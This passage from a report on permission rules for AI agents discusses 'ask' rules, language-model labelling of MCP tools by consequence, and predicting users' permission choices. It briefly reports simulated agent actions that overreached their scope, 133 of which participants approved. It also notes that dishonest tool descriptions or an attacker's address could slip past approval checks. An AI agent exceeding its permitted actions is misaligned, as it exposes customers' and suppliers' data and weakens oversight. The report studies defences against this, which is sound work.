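In the company's table, "approval required" postpones a decision. If Mailer needed approval for every email, the purchasing manager could get 60 requests a week and would probably stop reading them. Mailer's full entry is better because it settles everything in advance except new supplier addresses. An auditor tracing where data can go should give paths that depend on someone's approval their own label, because they are neither fully open nor closed.

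Yan suggests two ways software could help people write narrower rules. If someone repeatedly approves messages to the same recipient, the software could offer a rule that allows messages to that recipient but still asks about new ones. Before a user chooses an "ask" rule, the software could also estimate how many prompts the rule would produce. The experiment didn't test either idea.

### Labelling tools by their consequences

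People can't write good rules if they don't know what the tools do. Suppose Support gets a tool called "sync_contacts", which might update an address book or upload the whole customer list to an outside service. An employee who wants to prevent disclosure may not realise that a rule against sending data should cover this tool. Most employees would find it easier to write rules about consequences, such as spending or deleting, and have software work out which tools each rule affects.

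Yan built a program that does this for MCP tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads each tool's name, description and expected arguments, then labels the tool on three points:

- what it can do, such as read, delete, send or spend
- whether it handles sensitive data, such as health or financial records
- whether it affects other people, money or the physical world

The program then applies the user's rules whenever an agent calls the tool. If several rules apply, the strictest one wins.

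Three people labelled 120 tools as a standard for comparison. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it. For the first point, the model's labels exactly matched the people's for 69% of the tools. It got the main action right for 90%, sometimes with missing or extra secondary labels. The sample deliberately included difficult tools, so accuracy on ordinary ones might be higher.

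Yan also tried simpler methods on all 120 tools:

| Method | Exactly the right actions | Right main action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Searching for words such as "delete" | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Sorting tools into read, write and administer | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The word search usually found the main action but often got the full set of actions wrong. This is a problem for permission rules, because a tool's secondary action may be the dangerous one. If "sync_contacts" mainly updates records but also sends them externally, labeling it only "modify" would hide the disclosure.

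Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action to see how the model's mistakes would affect security. The model missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending the cases where the model was unsure to the user reduced the share of missed tools to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that needed someone's attention to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the model was confident in its wrong labels. It was also inconsistent on difficult tools. When it labelled ten of them ten times each, five got different action labels on different runs.

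These errors didn't affect the experiment with 113 people, because Yan had checked the category of every action beforehand, but they would matter in a company. The labels also describe what a tool can do in general, so they can't distinguish a harmless call from a dangerous one. Because both the model and the people relied on the tool's own description, a dishonest description could mislead them equally. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. It could still draft labels for the permissions table, but someone who knows the tools should check them.

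### Does predicting a choice show that it is right?

Software could also reduce the number of decisions by predicting what each person would choose. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant should be able to share in situations such as managing their health or finances. They then built a program that predicts a person's answers from their earlier choices and those of people with similar preferences.

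| Predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All predictions | 85.1% |
| Only those in which the program had high confidence | 94.4% |
| Without the person's earlier choices | 66.9% |

The program reached 94.4% accuracy only by leaving a substantial share of the decisions to the user. A history of only one to four earlier queries improved its accuracy by 10.8% compared with no history.

These figures are less impressive next to a program that always gives the most common answer. The tested program's precision was 92.8% and its recall 85.2%. If these describe the same decisions as the overall accuracy, about 70% of the participants' answers must have been the same, presumably "share", and always giving that answer would have been right equally often. The accuracy of 66.9% without any history may be no better than that.

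The more basic problem is that a prediction counts as "accurate" here if it matches what the person chose, and that choice may be a mistake. Wu and colleagues observe that participants often gave the assistant too much or too little permission. In Yan's experiment, a program that perfectly predicted people's approvals would have let through all 133 overreaching actions they approved. Learning from similar people wouldn't help if most of them make the same mistake.

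People also contradict their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants about some of the actions they would later see. In 56 cases, a participant said the assistant should never take an action, but later got a prompt about it because of an "ask" rule. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. A program trained on their earlier answers would have denied those 24 actions, while one trained on their later behaviour would have allowed them. We can't use accuracy to decide which program is better, because each is accurate about a different set of choices.

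People's preferences carry some authority when they share their own data. If Dana is happy for an assistant to know her home address, a program that correctly predicts that choice gives her most of what she needs. Company data is different because the purchasing manager decides on behalf of customers and suppliers, and company policy may forbid something she would happily approve. If she has approved every new supplier address for three years, a program that learns from her decisions would probably approve an attacker's address too.

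Predictions could still help identify decisions to double-check. If the program predicts that the manager will refuse an address and she approves it, a colleague could check the address before Mailer uses it. This might catch an occasional slip, but not a mistake she makes every time. To catch that, the colleague has to compare her decisions with something independent of them, such as the purpose in Mailer's entry or the company's contracts with its suppliers.
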